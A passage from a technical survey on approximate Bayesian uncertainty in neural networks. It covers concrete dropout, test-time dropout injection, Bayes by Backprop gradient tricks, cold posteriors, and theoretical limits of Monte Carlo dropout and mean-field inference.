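Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in a larger, non-linear network. On noise-free curves, the spread of the passes rose and fell with the height of the curve. They also trained the network on noisy labels that averaged 0.5 at every input. When the last layer had a bias (a trained constant that dropout does not touch), the network learned a bias of 0.5 and set its other weights to zero, so every pass gave the same output. Without the bias, the spread was the same at every input and grew with the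 dropout rate.

For outputs that vary widely, they suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers, because later non-linear layers can weaken the link between the output's size and its spread. They did not test this, but placement does matter in practice. In Müller and colleagues' object detector, dropout ranked errors better in the last eligible layer than in the first.

Weight decay also reduces epistemic uncertainty, since smaller weights make the forward passes agree more. But weights that are too small cannot fit the data, as *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) points out, so a network with a fixed dropout rate can lower its epistemic uncertainty only so far.

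### Learning the dropout rate

Choosing dropout rates by validation log-likelihood requires a separate training run for each combination of rates. With five candidate rates for each of ten layers, that is almost ten million runs. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) observe in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that users in practice pick a rate by hand to optimise a metric such as accuracy, which may not be the rate that gives good uncertainty estimates.

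Concrete dropout adjusts the rate of each layer by gradient descent, along with the weights. The obstacle is that a mask entry is either 0 or 1. A tiny change in the rate usually leaves the entry as it was and occasionally flips it, so the entry has no useful derivative. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth function of the rate $r$ and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

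The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A value of $\tilde z$ near 1 means the unit is dropped, so the layer multiplies the unit's output by $1-\tilde z$ and divides by $1-r$ to preserve the average. The number $t$ sets how sharp the transition is, and the published code uses 0.1.

With a dropout rate of 0.2, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives $\tilde z$ of about 0.000001, which keeps the unit, and $u=0.9$ gives 0.9997, which drops it. $\tilde z$ crosses 0.5 at $u=0.8$, so the unit drops out in 20% of draws. Only about 9% of draws give a $\tilde z$ between 0.05 and 0.95, but they account for nearly all of the derivative that training needs.

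A derivative is not enough without a sensible objective, because random masks usually hurt the fit, and the likelihood alone would tend to push the rate to zero. The counterweight is a part of the KL divergence that ordinary dropout training can ignore, since it is constant when the rate is fixed. For a layer with $K$ input units and weight matrix $M$, the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,H(r), \qquad H(r) = -r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$$

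The entropy $H(r)$ is largest at a rate of 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5, and more strongly in wide layers. For 512 units, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the KL term by about 188. The objective divides the KL term by the number of training examples, so this reduction comes to 0.19 with 1,000 examples but only 0.004 with 50,000. As data accumulate, the likelihood outweighs the KL term and the rate falls. The rate therefore depends on the amount of data, as it does not in Verdoja and Kyrki's formula.

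The experiments confirm that learned dropout rates tend to fall as the training set grows. On points from a noisy straight line, the rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On MNIST, they fell to zero in the first two layers as the training set grew, and most of the remaining rates rose with the width of the network. A network that labels each pixel of a street scene reached similar rates from starting values between 0.05 and 0.5. With learned rates, its score for overlap with the correct regions was 67.4, compared with 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 without dropout. The new layers added negligible computation, and the calibration error fell.

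Concrete dropout had a better log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four of the nine standard regression data sets and a worse one on five. These results required a final stage of training for the noise level $\tau$ alone. Without that stage, concrete dropout had the better log-likelihood on only one data set, although its predictions were equally accurate, so the noise estimate caused the shortfall. The user still has to choose the prior's length-scale, and in the street-scene experiment Gal and colleagues set the strength of the entropy term separately. Concrete dropout therefore replaces one setting per layer with a few settings for the whole network.

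### Switching dropout on after training

In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) ask whether Monte Carlo dropout requires training with dropout. They insert dropout layers into a network trained without them, then run random forward passes as usual. They credit this idea to Loquercio and colleagues and add a correction for the size of the resulting uncertainty.

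The correction is necessary because such a network was not trained with units missing. High dropout rates quickly ruin its predictions. Very low rates preserve them, but the passes barely differ, so the variance is much smaller than the squared errors. Ledda and colleagues therefore multiply the variance of every input by a common factor $C$. They set $C$ to the average ratio of squared error to dropout variance across the validation examples, which maximizes the log-likelihood.

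Suppose two validation examples have squared errors of 4 and 1 and dropout variances of 0.02 and 0.01. The ratios of squared error to variance are 200 and 100, so $C$, their mean, is 150, and rescaling multiplies every standard deviation by about 12. To choose the dropout rate, one computes $C$ for each candidate rate and keeps the one with the best log-likelihood after rescaling.

Rescaling does not change the order of inputs by uncertainty at a given dropout rate, so it can improve calibration but not the ranking of errors. It also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because the squared errors on the validation set include label noise. Since $C$ is an average of ratios, one validation example with almost no dropout variance can inflate the uncertainty of every other input.

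The comparison with trained-in dropout used eight small regression data sets and networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. Injected dropout was more accurate on average and had the better log-likelihood. But Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that these networks were so small that training with dropout made them underfit. The test therefore favoured injection and is weak evidence about large networks, where training with dropout often helps. On some data sets, trained-in dropout was about as well calibrated without rescaling as with it. This happened less often with injected dropout.

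The larger test was crowd counting, in which a convolutional network estimates the density of people across an image. The error grew exponentially over the original range of dropout rates, so Ledda and colleagues had to restrict the rates to between 0.001 and 0.01. Rescaling greatly improved the log-likelihood, but calibration remained poor. They measured calibration by the average gap between the share of labels that should fall inside an interval and the share that did. This gap was above 0.3 in most cases, and the worst possible value is 0.5. Adjusting $C$ a second time, to balance overconfidence against underconfidence, reduced the gap considerably but slightly lowered the log-likelihood. They had no network trained with dropout for comparison, and they left classification and OOD detection to future work.

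Injected dropout uses the same prediction procedure as Monte Carlo dropout, which is a training-based method, but it is post-hoc because it needs only a finished network and some labelled validation data. The variational argument does not apply to it. The weights were not optimised under the random masks, so there is no reason to regard the masked networks as samples from an approximate posterior. The spread of their outputs measures how sensitive a prediction is to missing units, and whether that sensitivity reflects epistemic uncertainty is an empirical question.

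### Reducing the noise in Bayes by Backprop's gradients

Bayes by Backprop has no shortcut that takes as little computation, because the standard deviations of the weights have to be learned during training. The method also doubles the number of parameters, slows each training step, and needs more steps because its gradients are noisy.

Much of the noise comes from a convenience of implementation. Training processes examples in minibatches, and the basic algorithm draws one set of weights for the whole batch. Every example then sees the same random deviation, so their gradients err together. If $v$ is the variance of one example's gradient and $c$ the covariance between two of them, the average over a batch of $B$ examples has variance

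$$\frac{v}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}\,c$$

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, but the second does not. With $v=1$ and $c=0.1$, the variance for a batch of 100 is 0.109, compared with 0.01 if each example had its own draw, and it stays above 0.1 however large the batch is.

#### The local reparameterisation trick

Drawing separate weights for every example solves the problem but is far too slow. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues avoid this by drawing the sums that enter the units instead of the weights. Let $a_i$ be the inputs to one unit and $w_i$ its weights, with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so the procedure is:

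1. Compute the mean of the sum, $\gamma = \sum_i a_i\mu_i$.
2. Compute its variance, $\delta = \sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$.
3. Draw a single $\zeta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Use $b = \gamma + \sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta$ as the input to the unit's non-linear function.

With inputs of 1 and 2, and weights with means of 0.5 and −0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the sum has mean 0.1 and variance 0.37. A draw of $\zeta=1$ gives a sum of about 0.71. The layer now needs a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million, and the covariance term vanishes. The gradient for each standard deviation also becomes less noisy, even for a single example, because each sum now depends on one random number instead of a thousand that obscured one another's effects.

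The trick is exact only for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions, so its sums are not independent, and drawing them separately would change their joint distribution. The trick also never draws the weights themselves, which are needed to estimate the KL divergence when the prior has no formula for it. The mixture prior that gave Bayes by Backprop its best results has no such formula, so using it with the trick requires an additional draw of the weights for the KL term.

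#### Flipout

Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, keep one shared draw and flip its signs differently for each example. Their method requires the deviations of different weights to be independent and symmetric around zero, and a mean-field Gaussian satisfies both conditions. For each batch, one draws a single matrix of deviations $\Delta W$. For each example $n$, one then draws two lists of random signs, $g_n$ with one sign per input and $h_n$ with one per unit, and uses

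$$\Delta W_n = \Delta W \circ \big(g_n h_n^\top\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. A weight with a shared deviation of 0.2 is thus 0.2 above its mean for about half of the examples and 0.2 below it for the rest. Because the distribution is symmetric, each example still sees correctly distributed weights, and the gradient remains unbiased. In the layer of 1,000 by 1,000, an example needs only 2,000 random signs.

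The computer flips the signs of the inputs, multiplies the whole batch by $\Delta W$, flips the signs of the results, and adds the product of the original inputs and the mean weights, so it doesn't have to build a separate weight matrix for each example. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, so a training step takes about twice as long as with a shared draw unless the two run in parallel. The local reparameterisation trick has the same overhead.

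The deviations of different examples are still not independent, since they share their absolute values. Wen and colleagues prove that flipping removes the part of the covariance due to the signs and leaves the part due to the absolute values. In every network they examined, the remaining part was so small that the variance kept falling in proportion to $1/B$. Unlike the local reparameterisation trick, flipout also works in convolutional and recurrent networks. It helps less with small batches, because the term $v/B$ then dominates and there is little covariance to remove.

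#### Mirrored draws

Le Folgoc and colleagues had convergence problems even on simple test cases when they used variational distributions that allow correlations. Their proposed fix, which also applies to a mean-field Gaussian, is to draw weights in pairs mirrored around the mean, $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ and $\mu-\sigma\epsilon$. In the earlier example with one weight, the gradient for the mean was $5w-8$, and averaging it over a mirrored pair gives exactly $5\mu-8$, which has no noise. The standard deviation, which was already harder to learn, benefits much less. At the same starting point, the noise in its gradient is 7.1 with a mirrored pair and 7.5 with two independent draws.

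### Weighting the KL term and choosing a starting point

The minibatches have to divide the complexity cost among them. If an epoch (one pass through the data) has $M$ minibatches, the simplest choice is to give each a share of $1/M$. Blundell and colleagues found that an uneven division worked well:

$$\pi_i = \frac{2^{M-i}}{2^M-1}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of batch $i$. With four batches, the shares are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Their argument is that the prior should dominate while the network has seen little data and fade as it sees more. With the 391 batches of their MNIST experiment, the formula is extreme. The first batch takes half of the cost, nearly 200 times its even share, and the first ten take 99.9%. The other 381 batches train with almost no KL term, and the cycle starts again in the next epoch.

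The starting standard deviations of the weights also affect training. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1. If $\rho$ starts at 0, every weight has a standard deviation of 0.69, and the noise in the unit's sum has a standard deviation of 22, which is far larger than the signal from ordinary starting weights. If $\rho$ starts at −5, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Practitioners therefore start with small standard deviations, so that training can make progress on the means first.

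The standard deviations may then stay close to their starting values. *BayesDLL* (Kim and Hospedales, 2023), which presents a software library for Bayesian networks, reports settings that allow a rough calculation. For MNIST, Kim and Hospedales trained on 30,000 images for at most 100 epochs, in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.5, and multiplied the KL term by 0.001. By the gradient formula in their paper, the KL term could increase a small standard deviation by less than 0.002% over the entire run. Without the factor of 0.001, the increase would be at most 1.6%. The likelihood can still reduce the standard deviations, but hardly anything can increase them, so the final uncertainty depends heavily on a starting value that few papers discuss. Consistent with this calculation, reducing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 changed the test error only from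 2.25% to 2.26%. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's gradient may behave differently.

#### Starting from pretrained weights

Training a large network from random weights on a small data set fails with or without Bayesian methods. On a collection of flower photographs, Kim and Hospedales found that an ordinary network of 43 million weights had an error of 94.6% when trained from scratch and 11.8% when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. To get the same benefit in Bayesian training, they centre the prior on the pretrained weights instead of on zero. The complexity cost then penalises moving the weights away from their pretrained values, so any weight that the new data do not constrain stays near its pretrained value.

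One version of Monte Carlo dropout masks individual weights instead of units, and a masked weight returns to its pretrained value instead of becoming zero. This disturbs the network less, and an existing network needs no new layers to use it.

On photographs of pets, the ordinary fine-tuned network had an error of 10.0%. Averaging five draws reduced the error to 9.3% with variational inference and 9.7% with dropout, and both methods also had lower calibration error. In a vision transformer with 305 million weights, the error was 8.7% for the ordinary network, 8.5% for variational inference and 8.4% for dropout. The differences are small and were reported without error bars, but the results show that both methods can train a network of this size. Both took at most twice the time and memory of ordinary training.

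### Units that collapse to the prior

The KL term can switch off parts of a network that would have been useful. The term is zero for a weight whose distribution equals the prior, so it pushes weights toward carrying no information about the data. Suppose a hidden unit has 784 incoming weights with means near zero and standard deviations of 0.1, under a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Each weight adds about 1.8 to the KL term, or roughly 1,400 for the unit. With 50,000 training examples, keeping the unit improves the objective only if it raises the average log-likelihood by more than about 0.028 per example. With 1,000 examples, it would have to raise it by about 1.4, which few single units can do.

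In Bayes by Backprop, if a unit improves the fit to the data by less than its weights add to the KL penalty, training can set its outgoing weights close to zero. Its incoming weights then have almost no effect on the predictions, and their distributions drift back to the prior, where their KL penalty is zero. This collapse is hard to reverse because almost no gradient from the data reaches the incoming weights. It is most likely early in training, before the unit has learned enough to offset its penalty.

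In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) identified this collapse as a reason a more flexible variational distribution can predict worse than a simpler one. Collapse also makes Blundell and colleagues' pruning experiment harder to interpret. The network might have been able to lose 95% of its weights because it never needed them, or because the objective had discouraged it from using them. Collapse would also fit their finding that error under a plain Gaussian prior rose with network size, although they did not check for collapse.

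Small starting standard deviations make collapse less likely, because the units can learn before the noise overwhelms them. Centring the prior on pretrained weights makes collapse less harmful, because a unit that returns to the prior is then centred on useful weights. The crudest remedy is to reduce the weight of the KL term.

### The cold posterior effect

Reducing the weight of the KL term often improves accuracy. But the objective approximates Bayesian inference only with the full KL term, so if the model and prior were right, changing the weight should not help.

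Papers sometimes treat two different ways of sharpening a posterior as one. A cold posterior raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. (This is unrelated to temperature scaling, which divides the logits.) Multiplying the KL term by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 raises only the likelihood to the power $1/\lambda$. In the example with one weight, the exact posterior is $\mathcal{N}(1.6,\,0.2)$. A temperature of 0.1 turns it into $\mathcal{N}(1.6,\,0.02)$. A KL factor of 0.1 gives about $\mathcal{N}(1.95,\,0.024)$, which is nearly as narrow, but its mean is closer to the data average of 2. This KL factor has the same effect as counting every observation ten times, and the factor of 0.001 in Kim and Hospedales's MNIST runs counts every image a thousand times.

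Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) brought the problem to wide attention in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled from the posterior instead of fitting a variational distribution, so a crude choice of $q$ could not be the cause. At a temperature of 1, predictions were worse than those of an ordinary trained network, and lowering the temperature improved them significantly.

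One explanation is that the likelihood is wrong. Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that the makers of image datasets often keep only images on which several labellers agree. If three people independently chose the same label, the image provides as much evidence as three observations, but the usual likelihood treats it as one, an error that a colder posterior partly corrects.

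Data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, may also explain the cold posterior effect. The copies contain some additional information, but the objective still counts only the original images. Kim and Hospedales relate their KL factor to this enlargement of the data set. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found little evidence of the effect without augmentation. A poor prior is a third possible explanation, and all three can contribute by amounts that vary between data sets.

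Reducing the weight of the KL term or lowering the temperature makes the sampled networks agree more, which lowers the estimated epistemic uncertainty. If the user chooses the weight or temperature for accuracy, that choice also helps determine the uncertainty estimates in Bayes by Backprop, as a hand-picked dropout rate does in Monte Carlo dropout.

### Costs and settings compared

In the table, $T$ is again the number of passes per prediction. The training costs come from different experiments and are only rough guides.

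| | Monte Carlo dropout | Concrete dropout | Injected dropout | Bayes by Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Same as an ordinary network | One more per dropout layer | Same as an ordinary network | Twice as many |
| Training cost | One ordinary run with dropout for each combination of rates tried | About one run with dropout | None, but a search over rates on validation data | About twice the time per step of dropout in the original experiment |
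| Prediction cost | $T$ passes | $T$ passes | $T$ passes | $T$ passes, each with newly drawn weights |
| Settings to tune | Dropout rates, layers, weight decay, noise level | Prior length-scale, strength of the entropy term, layers, noise level | Dropout rate, layers, scale factor | Prior, starting standard deviations, draws per step, weight of the KL term |
| Use of an existing network | Directly, if it was trained with dropout | As a starting point for further training | Directly, with labelled validation data | As a starting point or prior mean for further training |

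## Where the approximations depart from Bayesian inference

Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop both return a spread of predictions, which users interpret as if it came from a posterior. A posterior narrows as observations accumulate, and in a flexible model it leaves predictions uncertain wherever observations are missing. Both properties are easy to check. Dropout's spread can fail to narrow with more observations in a model with a single weight. In networks with one hidden layer, and often in deeper ones, both methods fail to keep predictions uncertain where observations are missing.

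### Dropout variance and the amount of data

Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for dropout variance does not include the number of labels. In the simplest case, a model outputs its only weight for every input and is trained on $N$ labels that average 2. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and no weight decay, the trained model predicts 0 in half of the forward passes and 2 in the other half, so the variance is 1 for any $N$. With a standard normal prior and label noise of variance 1, the exact posterior variance is $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.01 after 99 labels.

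The spread of Monte Carlo dropout's predictions need not shrink as the amount of data grows. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) credits this objection to Osband in 2016, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove a general version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Dropout training minimises an average loss over examples and masks, plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example a hundred times doesn't change that average, so the trained weights and the spread of predictions across dropout passes stay the same. Osband and his coauthors admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", but in practice it means that an agent that relies on dropout cannot distinguish data it has seen once from data it has seen a thousand times.

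The lemma holds the penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation makes the weight decay shrink in proportion to $1/N$. In the one-weight model, this makes the dropout variance a worse approximation to the posterior variance. With a length-scale and a precision of 1, the trained weight becomes $2N/(N+1)$, which equals the posterior mean. The dropout variance is a quarter of the square of this weight, so it rises with the data, from 0.25 after one label to 0.64 after four, and approaches 1.

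### Two replies to the objection

One reply is that the dropout rate need not stay fixed, since Concrete dropout learns it. The one-weight model is simple enough to test this. Adding Concrete dropout's entropy term to the objective and minimising over both the weight and the rate $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(2N^2/(N+1)\big)}$$

| Labels | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance, rate 0.5 | Learned rate | Dropout variance, learned rate |
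|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.0017 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000004 |

Learning the dropout rate does make the variance fall as the number of labels $N$ grows, but it falls exponentially, whereas the exact variance falls like $1/N$. After ten labels, the model is overconfident by a factor of about two million. When many units contribute to the output, dropping one does less harm, so the dropout rate starts to fall later. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that this gives no guarantee about the remaining error.

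*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* offers another reply, treating the random masks as part of the prior. A prior does not change with the data, so a fixed dropout rate is then not a flaw. But Bayesian predictions would have to use the *posterior* over masks. Suppose the weight is 2 and one mask, either on or off, applies to all N labels. The labels are then $e^{2N}$ times more probable with the mask on, so after four labels the posterior probability of "off" is about 0.0003. Monte Carlo dropout still switches the weight off in half of its passes, so on this view the spread of the passes is not a posterior spread. Le Folgoc and colleagues likewise describe the method as combining a single best estimate of the weights with masks drawn from their prior.

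### The undefined KL term

The derivation of Monte Carlo dropout replaced isolated points with very narrow normal distributions, because the KL divergence would otherwise be infinite. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) is the main critique of this step. Ghahramani also co-authored the original derivation.

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ exists only if $q$ gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under $p$. Dropout's $q$ violates this condition because it gives positive probability to isolated points, which have zero probability under both the prior and the posterior. The divergence is therefore undefined for every setting of the trained weights, so it can't be used to judge which setting is closer to the posterior.

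Gal tried a second repair in his 2016 thesis, moving both distributions onto a fine grid of values instead of widening the points. Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs lead to the same place. As the widths shrink or the grid gets finer, the divergence grows without limit, but the part that grows does not depend on the trained weights. Subtracting it leaves a finite quantity that they call the quasi-KL divergence:

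$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S) - \log Z_S$$

Here $S$ is the set of points to which $q$ assigns nonzero probability, $Z_S$ is the sum of the posterior density over those points, and $p_S$ is that density divided by $Z_S$. The gradients are the same as those Gal and Ghahramani used, so this justifies the training objective.

However, the usual guarantee of variational inference no longer holds. The minimum of an ordinary KL divergence is always zero, but the minimum of the quasi-KL divergence is $-\log Z_S$, which depends on the points. The corresponding lower bound also no longer applies to the evidence $p(D)$. Choosing the prior by maximising the objective may therefore favour priors under which dropout fits well over priors that explain the data. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users have to tune the prior's settings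 on validation data.

In the one-weight model with a fixed rate, dropout can put probability only on 0 and the trained weight. Minimising the quasi-KL divergence sensibly puts the trained weight at the peak of the posterior, but the other half of the probability stays at 0 because training cannot move it. Hron and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which a normal distribution confined to a few directions approximates a full one. Minimising the quasi-KL divergence then gives the directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does. But that distribution's directions and widths can be adjusted freely, which dropout with a fixed rate does not allow.

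#### A prior without a posterior

In Gaussian dropout, the problem is the prior. Kingma and colleagues wanted a prior under which the KL term would not depend on the weights' means, and the only one is the log-uniform prior, $p(w)\propto 1/|w|$, whose total probability is infinite. Some priors of this kind still yield a proper posterior, but Hron and colleagues prove that this one does not if, for at least one weight, the likelihood is continuous and positive where that weight equals zero, a condition that ordinary networks meet. The posterior then cannot be normalized, because the likelihood stays above some positive number near zero, where the integral of $1/|w|$ diverges.

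Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights makes the posterior finite, but the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. Hron and colleagues analyse a logistic regression with one weight and one observation. By their formula, the posterior mean is about 10.7 if the weight's size can range from 0.01 to 100, and about 72 if it can range from 0.001 to 1,000. The mean can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how the range widens.

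Hron and colleagues conclude that variational Gaussian dropout with this prior is a form of penalised maximum likelihood. The method may still predict well, because its penalty is well behaved even though the posterior is not, but its uncertainty estimates lose their usual meaning.

### Where dropout puts its probability

Le Folgoc and colleagues built a regression from ten evenly spaced bump-shaped functions, with randomly drawn true weights and known noise. Dropout either keeps each of the ten weights or sets it to zero, so its distribution over the weights consists of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ points, few enough to list in full. None of these points matches the true weights, so dropout assigns the true weights a probability of zero.

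The exact posterior has a formula here, and Le Folgoc and colleagues computed the KL divergence from it to each approximation. The divergence was infinite for dropout, 3.19 for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.84 for the most flexible of the normal distributions with correlated weights.

The infinite divergence is weaker evidence of a poor approximation than it appears. The comparison uses $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the reverse of the divergence that variational inference minimises, and this is infinite whenever the posterior $p$ is continuous and $q$ is concentrated on a finite set of points. It is therefore infinite for the single most probable setting of the weights, but also for a million exact draws from the posterior, which would be a good approximation.

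The stronger argument that dropout departs from Bayesian inference is that its points need not lie where the posterior is concentrated. A million draws from the posterior would fall mostly in the region that the data support. Dropout with ten trained weights instead gives 1,024 points, one with every weight on and the rest copies of it with some weights set to zero. This distribution has many peaks even when the posterior has only one. Gal and Ghahramani presented the many peaks as a feature of the predictive distribution, but Le Folgoc and colleagues call them a design artefact, unrelated to the model or the data. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) similarly argues that the masks make the predictions more diverse but do not explore the parameter space well enough to represent the posterior.

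None of these objections applies to Bayes by Backprop. Its normal distributions have a well-defined KL divergence from any ordinary prior, and their standard deviations can shrink as data accumulate. Its weakness is that it treats the weights as independent, and dropout has a version of this weakness too.

### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Imagine measurements taken at low and high temperatures, with none in between. A good method should be fairly sure of its predictions near the measurements and less sure in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that neither method can do this reliably with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They write $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$ for the variance of the network's output at $x$, without label noise, and establish three theorems:

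1. **Mean-field Gaussian, one hidden layer.** Take a straight line between inputs $p$ and $q$ that passes through the origin, or that crosses at a right angle the plane where one input variable is zero. At any point $r$ on the line that is closer to the origin (or to the plane) than both $p$ and $q$, $\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$.
2. **Monte Carlo dropout, one hidden layer, inputs never dropped.** $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$ is a convex function of $x$, so along any line segment it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.
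3. **Either method, two hidden layers.** For any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, some network matches both as closely as desired.

The proof for dropout takes only a few lines. Hidden unit $j$ receives $a_j(x)$, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and contributes $w_j\max(0,a_j(x))$ to the output on average. When it is on, the network scales its contribution up by $1/(1-r)$ to make up for the passes in which it is off. The units switch on and off independently, so by the variance formula for dropout

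$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j w_j^2\,\max\big(0,a_j(x)\big)^2$$

where $r$ is again the dropout rate. The function $\max(0,a)^2$ is flat for negative $a$ and a rising parabola for positive $a$, so its slope never decreases and it is convex. It remains convex as a function of $x$, because $a_j(x)$ is linear in $x$ apart from the constant. A sum of convex functions with non-negative factors is convex, which completes the proof.

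The mean-field proof needs one more step because the weights into the hidden units are random too. They add a second, non-convex term to the variance, but Foong and colleagues show that the variance still cannot peak between the two ends.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere on the line between them with dropout, or 0.14 with a mean-field Gaussian on the stretch that its theorem covers. A better optimiser, prior or weight decay would not raise these limits, because the theorems apply to every distribution in the two families.

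#### Why independence prevents a peak

A small invented example shows what the independence rules out. With one input, three ReLU units can form a tent:

$$\max(0,x+1) - 2\max(0,x) + \max(0,x-1)$$

This function is 0 at $x=-1$, rises to 1 at $x=0$ and is 0 again from $x=1$ onwards. Multiplying it by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output variance of 1 at $x=0$ and 0 at $x=\pm 1$. That is the desired shape, but it requires the three output weights to vary together, so that their effects cancel at $x=1$. If the weights have the same variances (1, 4 and 1) but vary independently, their effects don't cancel, and the output variance is 0 at $x=-1$, 1 at $x=0$ and 8 at $x=1$.

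#### What exact inference does

The theorems would matter little if the exact posterior had the same limitation, as it does in plain linear regression, where the exact predictive variance is also convex. To check whether it does in neural networks, Foong and colleagues fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to two clusters of points in two dimensions. They compared the approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using 250,000 samples, and with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network.

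The two references gave almost indistinguishable predictions, which were much less certain between the clusters than near them. Predictions from mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data. The model and prior therefore imply uncertainty in the gap that the approximations fail to capture.

### Deeper networks

The third theorem removes the obstacle in principle, and its construction is simple for a mean-field Gaussian. The second hidden layer needs two units. One outputs the desired mean, apart from a constant, and is multiplied by a weight that hardly varies. The other outputs the desired standard deviation and is multiplied by a weight with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives the desired variance without affecting the mean. For a variance of 4, for example, this unit outputs 2.

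Dropout cannot make a single weight vary without also changing its mean, so the dropout construction uses a pair of identical units with output weights of 1 and −1. Together they add nothing to the output when both are on or both are off, and they raise or lower it by the same amount when only one is on.

The dropout half of the theorem fails at any depth if the network drops its inputs. With a single input variable and a dropout rate of $r$, a fraction $r$ of the passes drop the input, so each of those passes gives the same output at every input value. Foong and colleagues deduce that if the standard deviation is below $\epsilon$ at two inputs, the mean predictions there can differ by at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{2/r}$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $r=0.05$, the limit is about 1.26. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian derivation of dropout requires dropout before every layer of weights, including the first,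 so a network cannot satisfy both the derivation and the theorem's condition. The limit weakens quickly as the number of input variables grows, so it should hardly matter for images.

#### What training finds

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two clusters. At 300 points along the line between the clusters, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by each method's, so a ratio of 1 would mean agreement.

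Both methods were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. With a smaller prior variance, both tended to be less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the clusters. The reference is less certain for deeper networks, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo confirmed it for one and two hidden layers but was too hard to run reliably beyond that. The comparison at ten layers therefore assumes that a network with 50 units per layer still behaves like an infinitely wide one.

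The uncertainty in the gap could be missing because the optimiser fails to find good solutions or because the ELBO is higher for bad ones. To test this, Foong and colleagues started two-layer networks from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap. They then changed the objective in small steps from matching the reference to the ELBO, and trained on the ELBO alone for another 100,000 iterations. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared. Since the optimiser started at a good solution and moved away from it, the objective is at least partly responsible.

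### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a network selects the examples to label next, usually those with the most uncertain predictions. Foong and colleagues tested this on a naval propulsion data set with 14 input variables and 11,934 examples. Each run started with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, choosing the most uncertain remaining example and retraining from scratch each time. The table gives the test error (RMSE) averaged over 20 runs, with random selection for comparison. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

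| Method | Selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | uncertainty | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| | random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| | random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

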